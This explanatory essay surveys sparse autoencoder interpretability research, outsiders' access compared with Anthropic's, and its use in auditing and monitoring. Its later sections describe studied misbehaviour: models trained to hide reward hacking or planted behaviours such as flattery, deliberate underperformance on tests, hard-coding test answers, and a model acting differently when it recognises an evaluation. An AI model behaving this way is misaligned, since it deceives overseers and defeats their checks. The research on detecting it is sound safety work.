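In the influential paper *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Samuel Marks and colleagues traced how features inside a language model affect one another and the model's output, and then edited the resulting circuits. McDougall and colleagues cite this work as a way to identify and remove spurious correlations. For example, a program that guesses people's jobs from their biographies might rely partly on their gender. Someone who finds the gender features can switch them off and leave the features for work in place, without needing new biographies in which gender and job are unrelated.

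Lieberum and colleagues covered every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B largely to make this kind of analysis possible in larger models. They trained separate dictionaries on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream. Replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction hurt the model's predictions most, which makes sense because a single attention or MLP layer adds only a small part of the stream.

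Gemma Scope 2 also includes transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP layer's output from its input. They therefore describe what the layer does and not only what it contains. Some transcoders connect several layers, a design from Anthropic. In the most complete version, every layer's features can contribute to every later layer, so the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. DeepMind released that version only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

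The chat versions of Gemma 3 are the closest comparison to Sonnet, because Anthropic had also studied Sonnet after it was trained as an assistant. McDougall and colleagues took the dictionaries for the base models and trained them further on the chat models' answers to real users' questions. Google DeepMind's announcement shows a feature for online scams and fraudulent emails, and Anthropic had also found a feature for this subject in Sonnet. In another example, the model first answered that it had no personal preferences, but with a set of pirate features activated it said it loved plundering. These examples were hand-picked, as many of Anthropic's were, but outsiders can download the model and the dictionaries and test them.

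The Qwen team gives examples closer to ordinary product development. In one, a Qwen3 model had answered an English question partly in Chinese. The researchers ranked the features by activation on the faulty answer and found a strongly active one for Chinese text. They suppressed it by subtracting a multiple of its direction from the residual stream during generation, and the model then answered entirely in English. In another example, adding a multiple of the direction for classical Chinese made the model continue a modern story in a classical style.

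The team also used features to change the models permanently. During fine-tuning, it penalized features for unwanted languages so that the models would mix languages less often. To reduce endless repetition, it strengthened repetition features to generate samples of the fault, which is otherwise rare, and then used these as bad examples in further training. Outsiders could try similar training on any open model, but only Anthropic can retrain Claude.

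### How long the lag was

The lag is shortest when measured by number of features. Anthropic's smallest dictionary for Sonnet had about a million features, and DeepMind released dictionaries of that size for Gemma 2 2B and 9B within three months. But Anthropic's largest had 34 million features. The widest in either Gemma collection has about a million, so the main public collections had still not matched Anthropic's largest by December 2025, 19 months later.

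The size of the language model also matters. If the outside guess of about 70 billion parameters for Sonnet is roughly right, Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B is a closer match than any dictionary for Gemma 2. Meta released Llama 3.3 in December 2024, so Goodfire's dictionary came more than six months after Anthropic's paper. For a chat model with a million-feature dictionary, the closest match in the table is Gemma 3 27B, whose dictionary came 19 months after the paper.

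The lag behind Anthropic was therefore probably about three months for applying the method with a similar number of features, and at least six months for applying it to a model that might be as large as Sonnet. Anthropic's paper did not attempt to cover a whole model, so there was no lag in that area.

Outside researchers were delayed mostly by a lack of computing to train very large dictionaries and of engineers to make that work, rather than by a lack of model weights. Meta had released a 70-billion-parameter Llama before Anthropic's paper appeared, and it released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that the best publicly available closed models had first reached that model's benchmark score 71 days earlier. So by that summer outsiders could download a model about as capable as the best closed models of May 2024, and Sonnet was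 only Anthropic's medium-sized model. DeepMind had both the computing and the engineers, and it moved quickly.

More money could have removed much of this obstacle, but it could not have given outsiders Sonnet's activations, because Anthropic kept the model proprietary for what Templeton and colleagues described as safety and competitive reasons. Anthropic has since helped research on open models in another way. In May 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a newer method that translates activations into ordinary sentences. The team released the training code and trained versions for popular open models. Samuel Marks, one of the co-authors at Anthropic, had earlier worked on *Sparse Feature Circuits*. Callum McDougall moved in the other direction, co-authoring the Sonnet paper before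 leading Gemma Scope 2.

The gap in capability between open and closed models is now about three months. Raschka calculated that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the score of the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days before 3 December 2026. The gap had been 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average gap of four months since January 2026.

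These figures compare publicly available models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The figures also don't cover dictionaries. The Gemma and Qwen collections stop at models with 35 billion parameters, so someone who wants to study the best open models with sparse autoencoders may first have to train their own. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that more capable models will need larger autoencoders.

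## Later tests of whether the features are real and useful

The two 2023 papers agreed, which showed that different groups using sparse autoencoders can get similar results. The features could still describe a model's activations conveniently but have little to do with how the model works. Since 2024, researchers have compared the features with random directions and with features from random networks and repeated training runs. They have also tested whether the features work better than simpler tools on practical tasks.

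An early test on OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, gave reason for doubt. Previous research had shown that the model represents the state of the board, so researchers knew some of what a dictionary should contain, which they usually don't. A 2024 report found features for only 9 of 180 facts about the board. Other researchers who had trained autoencoders on the same model got very similar results.

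### Random networks

Anthropic's 2023 control, an autoencoder trained on a model with shuffled weights, covered a single layer. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and two colleagues at the University of Bristol ran similar controls on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced each weight matrix with random numbers with the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained token vectors and randomised the rest, and in a third they used the snapshots EleutherAI had saved before training began.

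They then trained TopK autoencoders on every version and had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 features from each. To score a description, they gave the same model passages with certain tokens marked and asked whether the marks fitted the description. On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. Scores were near chance only in a control where a token got a new random vector each time it appeared. On the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones.

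In Anthropic's automated test of activations, the shuffled model had a higher median score than the trained one. Heap and colleagues therefore overstate the result of Anthropic's control when they write that automated scores distinguished the trained and random models. Both studies found that random networks produce mostly features that fire on one token, such as "trainers" or "papers", wherever it appears. Features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens in the trained Pythia models, but not in the random ones.

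A random network may give interpretable features because it preserves sparse structure already present in its input. Suppose the network's input vectors are sparse sums of directions, **x** = *D***z**, where most entries of **z** are zero. Multiplying by any matrix *W* gives *W***x** = (*WD*)**z**, which has the same sparse coefficients and new directions. An autoencoder can then recover structure that came from the text. Heap and colleagues found some support for this in toy models, and also signs that random networks make their inputs sparser, but they did not settle which effect matters more in transformers. They stress that trained models may well have features that random ones lack, but that the automated score cannot show this.

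### Random dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), from HSE University and several other institutions, randomised part of the autoencoder rather than the language model. They tested Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. In one version, they fixed the feature directions at their random starting values and trained only the encoder. In another, they kept the encoder's weights random, so chance largely determined which text activated each feature. In a third, less strict version, they let the feature directions change but kept their cosine similarity to the starting values at 0.8 or above.

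The softer version did nearly as well as ordinary training. It explained 79% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for ordinary training, and scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90. It also matched ordinary dictionaries on RAVEL, a test of whether someone can edit one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

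This result is less damning than it sounds, because the softer version still had plenty of room to learn. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, which has 2,304 dimensions, typically have a similarity of about 0.02. With completely fixed directions, the explained variance fell to 58% and the RAVEL score fell to around 0.6, from a little over 0.7.

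The probing results, which test whether a single feature can identify a concept such as a person's profession, are harder to explain away. Accuracy was 0.70 with both ordinary training and fixed random directions, and 0.65 with a fixed random encoder, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

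Noise in the tests is part of the trouble. Chanin, affiliated with Decode Research, MATS and University College London, audited SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). On the same layer of Gemma 2 2B that Korznikov and colleagues used, though with a different dictionary, two single-run scores on the one-feature probing test had to differ by 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful. Many of the gaps they measured on this test are smaller than that.

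Two other SAEBench tests, both based on the method in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, failed because at some settings they gave a dictionary worse scores the longer it trained. Chanin also compared four variants of the Matryoshka design, using three training runs of each. Only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured only reconstruction. Some of the reported progress in autoencoder design may therefore be noise.

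Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on synthetic data, where the true features are known. In 2022, Conjecture's autoencoders had recovered 512 features in 256 dimensions almost perfectly. The new test put 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

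When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3. TopK's result shows that the features could be recovered from the data, but BatchTopK reconstructed the data fairly well while missing almost all of them. Conjecture's researchers had worried about this problem in 2022.

### Different runs, different features

If a dictionary contains the model's own features, training it again from a different random start should give the same features. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), whose authors include Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey of the Conjecture report, found that its training runs were robust to a change of random start, but it compared only two starts.

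Paulo and Belrose (2025) of EleutherAI got a much worse result in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two TopK dictionaries of 32,768 features on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order, then paired the features to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of features were shared, compared with 30% for dictionaries of about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B.

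Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87, but its closest match in the other dictionary fired on fragments of longer words. Even when Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. A single dictionary therefore probably misses many interpretable features.

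Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. Both 2023 teams used the older ReLU design, which penalizes the coefficients and was more stable than TopK. For this reason, and because they were mostly small, the 2023 dictionaries may have been more repeatable than many later ones.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues at the company T-Tech, reports more agreement between dictionaries. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features each on GPT-2. On average, a feature from one dictionary had a close match in about 75% of the others. This is higher than the EleutherAI figure but does not contradict it, because the dictionaries were smaller, the language model was different and only the decoder directions had to match.

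Most features reappeared either in nearly every run (stable) or in almost none (unstable). When Gerasimov and colleagues removed stable features, both the reconstruction and the model's predictions got much worse than when they removed four times as many unstable ones, a number chosen because unstable features fire less often. Unstable features also tended to concern the surface form of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

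The unstable features also lay in much the same region of the activation space across runs. Two pairs of directions can span the same plane without sharing a direction, and something similar seems to happen here on a larger scale, with the autoencoder repeatedly finding the region but dividing it into different features. The region is therefore more likely to reflect something real than any single unstable feature in it.

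### Whether a correct set exists

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues asked whether a larger dictionary gets closer to a canonical set of features. They define a canonical set as unique, complete and atomic (its members do not break down into smaller parts). The researchers, who included Sharkey, Joseph Bloom and Neel Nanda, worked independently or at Durham University, Decode Research or Apollo Research.

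To test whether smaller dictionaries were complete, they added features from larger ones. A feature that improved the reconstruction added new information, while one that made it worse duplicated information the smaller dictionary already had. Of the 1,536 features in one GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size. One of these fired on the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary reconstructed text with that phrase unusually badly. New features appeared with each increase in size they tested this way, up to 12,288 features.

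To test whether features are atomic, the team trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. It reconstructed each direction from about four of 2,304 simpler ones. The feature for Albert Einstein split into directions for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time.

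Bricken and colleagues had worried that the sparsity penalty might favor combined features. A small dictionary represents a blue square with one feature for blue and another for square, while a larger one can use a single feature for blue squares, which is sparser but adds nothing new.

The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the breakdown of Einstein leaves a lot out, and the model might still treat Einstein as a unit. Leask and colleagues note that they did not test dictionaries as large as Anthropic's for Claude 3 Sonnet. They advise trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task.

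### Detecting known concepts

A dictionary could be useful even if it is only one of many possible descriptions. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether dictionaries help with probing, which means training a simple classifier to detect something from a model's activations. Three of the five were at MIT, and the other two, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda, have both worked at DeepMind.

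An autoencoder cannot add information, since it computes its features from the same activations that an ordinary probe uses. It could still help when data is poor, because if one feature already represents the concept, a classifier has less to learn and should need fewer examples.

The team collected 113 tasks, such as telling whether a headline ran on the front page. They used Gemma 2 9B with DeepMind's public dictionaries, and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. For each task, they picked whichever of several methods did best on validation data and tested it on new data. They did this with and without probes built on features among the methods, and compared the results.

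With plenty of data, the researcher would pick a feature-based probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and would get slightly worse results on average. Features also didn't help on average when the training data was cut to as few as two examples, when one answer was made much rarer than the other, or when up to half of the examples were given random wrong labels. When the test text differed from the training text, for instance by being in another language, an ordinary probe usually did better. This is strong evidence, because Chanin found that the SAEBench test built on these 113 tasks was the most reliable in the audit.

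Anthropic had also explored this use in *Using dictionary learning features as classifiers*, but presented the results as preliminary, like experiments described at a lab meeting. Kantamneni and colleagues tested other uses that Bricken and colleagues had suggested in 2024, such as detecting something spread over many tokens and finding faults in a dataset. Features looked promising for both at first, but improved versions of the simple methods did just as well.

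### Steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), from Stanford University and a group called Pr(AI)²R, compared ways of detecting a concept and of steering a model, which means making it bring a concept into its answers. It took its concepts from published descriptions of Gemma Scope features, 500 for each of four layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores zero overall.

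The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
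| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Templeton and colleagues had compared features in Claude 3 Sonnet with difference of means, a simple method that subtracts one average activation from another. The features usually steered better, but the comparison used only one or two texts of each kind. AxBench used 72 of each kind, and difference of means did better than the features.

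Much of the failure in detection comes from the features' descriptions. When Wu and colleagues instead picked the feature that best fitted labelled examples, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, about as good as counting words. Picking features this way did not improve steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), of the Technical University of Denmark, partly defended the features in *Steering LLMs?*. They used the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and looked for Gemma Scope features that fired often in posts with a given tag and seldom in others. They dropped features with little influence on the output and kept up to 50 of the best matches. When they tuned the steering strength separately for each match, features steered Gemma 2 9B almost as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as a prompt.

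This shows that some features are good for steering and that AxBench underrated them. But Jørgensen and Hansen started from whichever tags had a well-matched feature, and the dictionary may have no good feature for the particular concept someone needs to steer towards. Their method also needs labelled text, although one attraction of sparse autoencoders was supposed to be that they don't need labels.

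### DeepMind's retreat and the case for discovery

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results of its own and gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The team had released Gemma Scope only seven months earlier, so it had a stake in the method and more than enough computing power to pursue it. DeepMind continued some work on the method, releasing dictionaries for Gemma 3 that December.

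The best reply to the probing and steering results is that they test autoencoders on concepts researchers already know. A researcher who has examples of a known concept can train a classifier directly. Autoencoders might instead be useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. Wu and colleagues accept part of this, noting that the supervised methods in AxBench require the concept to be specified in advance and that these methods and autoencoders can complement each other.

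Kantamneni and colleagues mention studies in which features exposed a bias in a classifier and undesirable habits in a model trained to predict human preferences, though they note that each study examined a single case and that the comparisons varied in rigour. Their own attempts at discovery were less encouraging, because simpler methods also found the misleading patterns that features revealed in datasets.

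Features that vary between training runs do less harm in discovery than in most other uses. If one run turns up a suspicious feature, researchers can check it by other means, so it matters little that another run would have missed it. But Elhage and colleagues had also hoped that a full list of features would let researchers say what a model does not do, and a dictionary cannot support such claims if a second run can produce thousands of interpretable features that the first one missed. Auditing experiments, in which researchers search a model for a planted flaw, test discovery more directly than any benchmark of known concepts.

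### The 2023 result in light of the tests

Both 2023 teams claimed that features were easier to interpret than neurons and affected the model's output in sensible ways. Most of the later tests did not compare features with neurons, so they do little to challenge the first claim. The few direct comparisons have mixed results. Jørgensen and Hansen cite a 2025 study that found features more monosemantic than neurons, while Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which neurons were better at separating geographical facts.

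The second claim needs more caution than it seemed to in 2023. The RAVEL results show that an edit can work well even when the directions have stayed fairly close to random ones. The Pythia team's sentence-swapping experiment compared its features with principal components but not with a partly random dictionary, which might have done better than expected. Anthropic's tests of output are stronger evidence because they included a random model, which failed them.

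Later tests cast the most doubt on the idea that the features are the model's own parts and that a large enough dictionary would list them all. Neither 2023 paper had claimed to show this, and both had questioned whether there was a single correct answer. A dictionary now seems more likely to contain a core of features that any run would find, along with many others that depend on its size, its design and chance.

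Outsiders could do nearly all of this testing themselves. The nine main studies all used models whose weights anyone can download.

| Study | Main models | Authors' affiliations |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, Llama 3 8B | EleutherAI |
| Heap and colleagues | Pythia, 70M to 6.9B | University of Bristol |
| Wu and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Stanford, Pr(AI)²R |
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B | Durham, Decode Research, Apollo Research, independent |
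| Kantamneni and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B | MIT, with two DeepMind researchers |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3 8B | HSE University and others |
| Chanin | Gemma 2 2B | Decode Research, MATS, University College London |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | Gemma 2 9B | Technical University of Denmark |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | T-Tech |

University researchers took part in seven of the nine studies. Five of the studies used DeepMind's Gemma Scope dictionaries, so outsiders relied partly on DeepMind's computing to find the method's weaknesses. None of the nine examined Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude, the largest of which has 34 million features, or OpenAI's for GPT-4, the largest of which has 16 million. The largest dictionary they tested had about a million. In the EleutherAI experiments, larger dictionaries were less similar to one another.

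## What researchers with and without access to Claude could find, 2025 to 2026

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks, Trenton Bricken and colleagues had teams audit a model without knowing what to look for. The model had learned reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the developers intended. The researchers then trained it to hide this aim from people who tried to make it confess. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the aim.

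Three of the four teams succeeded, which shows that auditors can find a hidden aim of this kind, but four teams are too few to show how reliably. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. Four teams are also too few to show what a tool or a level of access contributes. If only one team lacks a certain tool and only one team fails, they will be the same team a quarter of the time even if the tool is useless. Teams also differ in skill, and they cannot repeat the search once they know the answer.

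In another 2025 study, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, the hidden behaviour was deliberately doing badly on tests. Black-box access, which covers a model's inputs and outputs but not its activations, was not enough to identify the models that did this. Auditors may therefore need activations to find some behaviours, though this result does not show that activations would suffice.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

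Bricken and others made the hidden-objective test repeatable in July 2025 by replacing the human teams with AI agents. Sheshadri and colleagues then applied the idea to open models. They trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 behaviours that it would not admit to. Some, such as flattering every user, appear in ordinary conversation, while others, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in particular settings.

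The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the assistant had shown it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, and the one called KTO worked better. The combinations gave 56 models.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target model, and in most experiments it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each target with each tool, so the overall success rate for each tool comes from 896 runs.

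The SAE tool used Goodfire's public dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers ran each target on 50 general questions and took the 50 most active features at every token. A language model then discarded the tokens whose features had no common theme, because these were probably noise.

With chat alone, the investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of target. The three best tools did not use activations at all:

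- An auxiliary model wrote many varied pieces of plain text for the target to continue, without the usual chat format (58.0%).
- The target wrote the user's messages instead of the assistant's (53.2%).
- The target had to begin its answers with words chosen for it (51.6%).

These tools still require more than chat access, because a developer's public service may not let customers remove the chat format or write the start of a reply. Outsiders could therefore be at a disadvantage in auditing a production model even when the audit doesn't require activations. On an open model, they can do both themselves.

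The five tools that read or altered activations helped most on the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and were trained less strongly against confessing. On these models, the tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained with KTO, they lowered it slightly.

SAEs did help with one model that was sceptical of proposed AI laws. The investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAEs. The SAEs showed active features for AI governance and criticism of government, and the investigator followed up with questions about AI policy. If SAEs made no difference, a single comparison would show a gain this large less than 1% of the time. But the researchers chose this case from many as an illustration, and three other tools did better on the same model, with 14 or 15 successes.

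The investigator sometimes missed a behaviour even when SAEs found relevant features. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers directly into its code. SAEs found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A more capable investigator might have made better use of those features. Sheshadri and colleagues think that how a tool is packaged may matter less as agents improve.

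Planted behaviours are also an imperfect substitute for flaws that arise by themselves. The narrow training used to plant them changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, which may make the audit too easy. But Goodfire made its dictionary for the ordinary version of Llama, so the dictionary may lack features for whatever the extra training added.

Outsiders can repeat the whole experiment because Sheshadri and colleagues released the models, the training data and the agent. It would have been harder for outsiders to create the experiment in exactly the same way, because the example conversations came from a "helpful-only" version of Claude Sonnet, a kind of model that developers normally don't release.

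### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the recognition of tests

Outsiders cannot run an SAE audit on Claude. Anthropic has described some of its own SAE work in system cards, the long reports it publishes with new models. In the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the researchers wanted to know whether the model behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested.

Tim Hua, an outside researcher who commented on the experiments in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, writes that Sonnet 4.5 became increasingly aware of evaluations during the later stages of its training. SAE features related to evaluations, including one for AI safety, also activated more often. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes one scenario that activated such features, a series of emails designed to lure the model into blackmail.

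The researchers then suppressed these features by steering the activations along the features' directions. The model mentioned tests much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Transformer reports that it was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* covers the effects in single scenarios built to tempt the model and in longer conversations run by an automated auditor.

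Anthropic concluded that the model's recognition of tests influenced some of its behaviour even when the model did not mention it. This is plausible, but suppressing the features could have increased misbehaviour for other reasons. Suppressing a feature that represents AI safety might weaken the model's concern for safety as well as its suspicion of a test. A strong enough edit along almost any direction can also make a model behave worse. Separating these explanations requires comparing the features with other directions at the same strength, and only people with access to the model's activations can make or repeat that comparison.

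Customers can check part of this account by giving Claude similar scenarios and counting how often it writes that it suspects a test. They cannot tell whether a feature was active when Claude did not mention a suspicion, or how the features changed during training, because tracking those changes requires unreleased snapshots as well as the final weights.

Similar research is possible on other models. In 2025, Tim Hua, Samuel Marks, Neel Nanda and another researcher trained a model to be aware of evaluations, then steered it to act as if it were in real use. Outsiders can also study changes during training when a developer releases enough material. Ai2, a research institute that makes open models, describes how Goodfire used Ai2's fully open tools for the later stages of training, traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and tested fixes. Such work can show that the methods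 are sound, but it cannot confirm the finding about Sonnet 4.5.

### Monitoring the training of Claude Mythos Preview

By 2026, Anthropic was also using SAE features to monitor models during training. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on large-scale monitoring of the model's activations during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. *Section 4b*, part of a third-party summary of the card, describes an automated system that identified features for reward hacking, deception, awareness of evaluations and distress, and regularly sampled training transcripts to look for them.

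False positives do less harm in this use than in the automatic shutdown Robert Huben had imagined for Claude 3 Sonnet. A feature that fires too easily would waste some of a reader's time, but it would not stop the model from working. The system would still miss anything the dictionary had no feature for.

The researchers also looked into overly aggressive actions, such as destructive ones, and the features behind them. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same summary, they trained the autoencoder on activations about two thirds of the way through the model. Its features included "security bypass", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". To find the ones that influenced an action, the researchers used gradient attribution, which in its basic form multiplies two numbers:

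attribution of feature *j* = *c*ⱼ × (change in the output per unit change in *c*ⱼ)

If a feature has strength 2 and each extra unit raises an action's score by 0.3, its attribution is 0.6. One backward pass through the model gives this estimate for every feature at once, whereas the Pythia team had rerun its model with each feature switched off in turn. The estimate can be wrong if a feature's effect is far from proportional to its strength.

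Outsiders cannot verify these features in Mythos Preview, but they have studied the same problem in other models. In September 2026, Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* reported a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking. Goodfire detected it with probes, which it says take little enough compute to use in real time. This fits the earlier finding that probes do not need a dictionary to detect a known concept.

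### Descriptions in ordinary language

Anthropic kept using SAEs after DeepMind made them a lower priority in March 2025. It used them on Mythos Preview about a year later, and it monitored Claude Opus 4.7 with similar white-box methods, which look inside the model. But it was also developing an alternative, natural language autoencoders (May 2026).

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes an autoencoder in which one part translates an activation into a description and another tries to recover the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both parts when the recovered activation closely matches the original. The method produces descriptions directly, so nobody has to label features afterwards.

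*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that the method's descriptions showed Claude recognizing an evaluation in 26% of cases on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of programming problems. In real conversations with users who had agreed to the use of their data for training, the figure was under 1%. The large difference suggests that the descriptions reflect something real about how the model tells the two apart. Individual descriptions could still be false, because training rewards the text for helping to reconstruct the activation, and a false detail might not make the reconstruction less accurate.

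Anthropic's later card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use. Sonnet 5 also mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, though Anthropic saw only modest effects on its behaviour. It is unclear how much Anthropic still relies on SAEs for its newest models. Outsiders can test the newer method on open models, but not on Claude.

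### Researchers who moved

By this time, SAE researchers were no longer clearly divided into insiders and outsiders. Hoagy Cunningham of the Pythia team co-wrote two posts in Anthropic's August 2024 research update. The posts addressed the lack of a good measure of whether a dictionary is interpretable, a problem both 2023 teams had faced.

Cunningham and coauthors proposed two tests. In the first, Claude wrote pairs of sentences that were as alike as possible except for one concept, such as photosynthesis or sarcasm. The researchers picked features that fired on only one sentence of a pair, showed Claude other text that activated each feature, and asked which sentence the feature had fired on. This can reveal that an apparent flower feature fires on one kind of flower and not another. In the second test, Claude saw examples for two features and had to decide which one a new passage would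 activate.

The team used these tests to compare designs that outside researchers had proposed. The new designs all did better than Anthropic's standard one and performed about as well as one another. Cunningham was now helping Anthropic choose among outsiders' improvements to the method. The team ran the comparison on a medium-sized model, so it did not require a frontier one. The dictionaries had about 260,000 features and were trained on 400 million tokens, and the team scored them with Claude 3 Haiku.

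Other outside researchers have also gone on to work with Anthropic. Aidan Ewart, another author of the Pythia paper, worked on AuditBench in Anthropic's fellowship programme. Arthur Conmy, who had worked on DeepMind's autoencoders, is listed on the AuditBench paper as a member of Anthropic. Subhash Kantamneni, who led the study questioning whether SAEs help with probing, later co-wrote Anthropic's paper on natural language autoencoders. Thomas McGrath, who had analysed Anthropic's toy models while at DeepMind, instead went to Goodfire, where he is a senior author of its work on reward hacking.

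Anthropic could already read what independent researchers published. When it hires one, it gains their labor and also learns about their failed experiments and half-finished ideas. The researcher gets to study Claude, while other outsiders benefit only from what the company then decides to publish.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Since October 2026, staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, have been able to work inside Anthropic with employee-like access. Anthropic announced the arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), explaining that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. It would instead let evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions.

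Anthropic has given six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It can require them to redact some sensitive findings but cannot veto publication, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic is also working with the evaluator SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

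OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named four organisations that would work with the company. Their agreements differ a good deal. The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the passages from OpenAI and Apollo quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

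| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it may examine | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, six people for four months | selected models, training snapshots, training data and monitoring records | two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information |
| Goodfire | the inside of models, to monitor and debug training | lessons from the work, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |
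| METR | snapshots, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | its assessment, under OpenAI's rules on publication |
| Transluce, for six weeks | a few models, including an unreleased one, with their raw written reasoning and some private tests | a report on released models only, with possible redactions |

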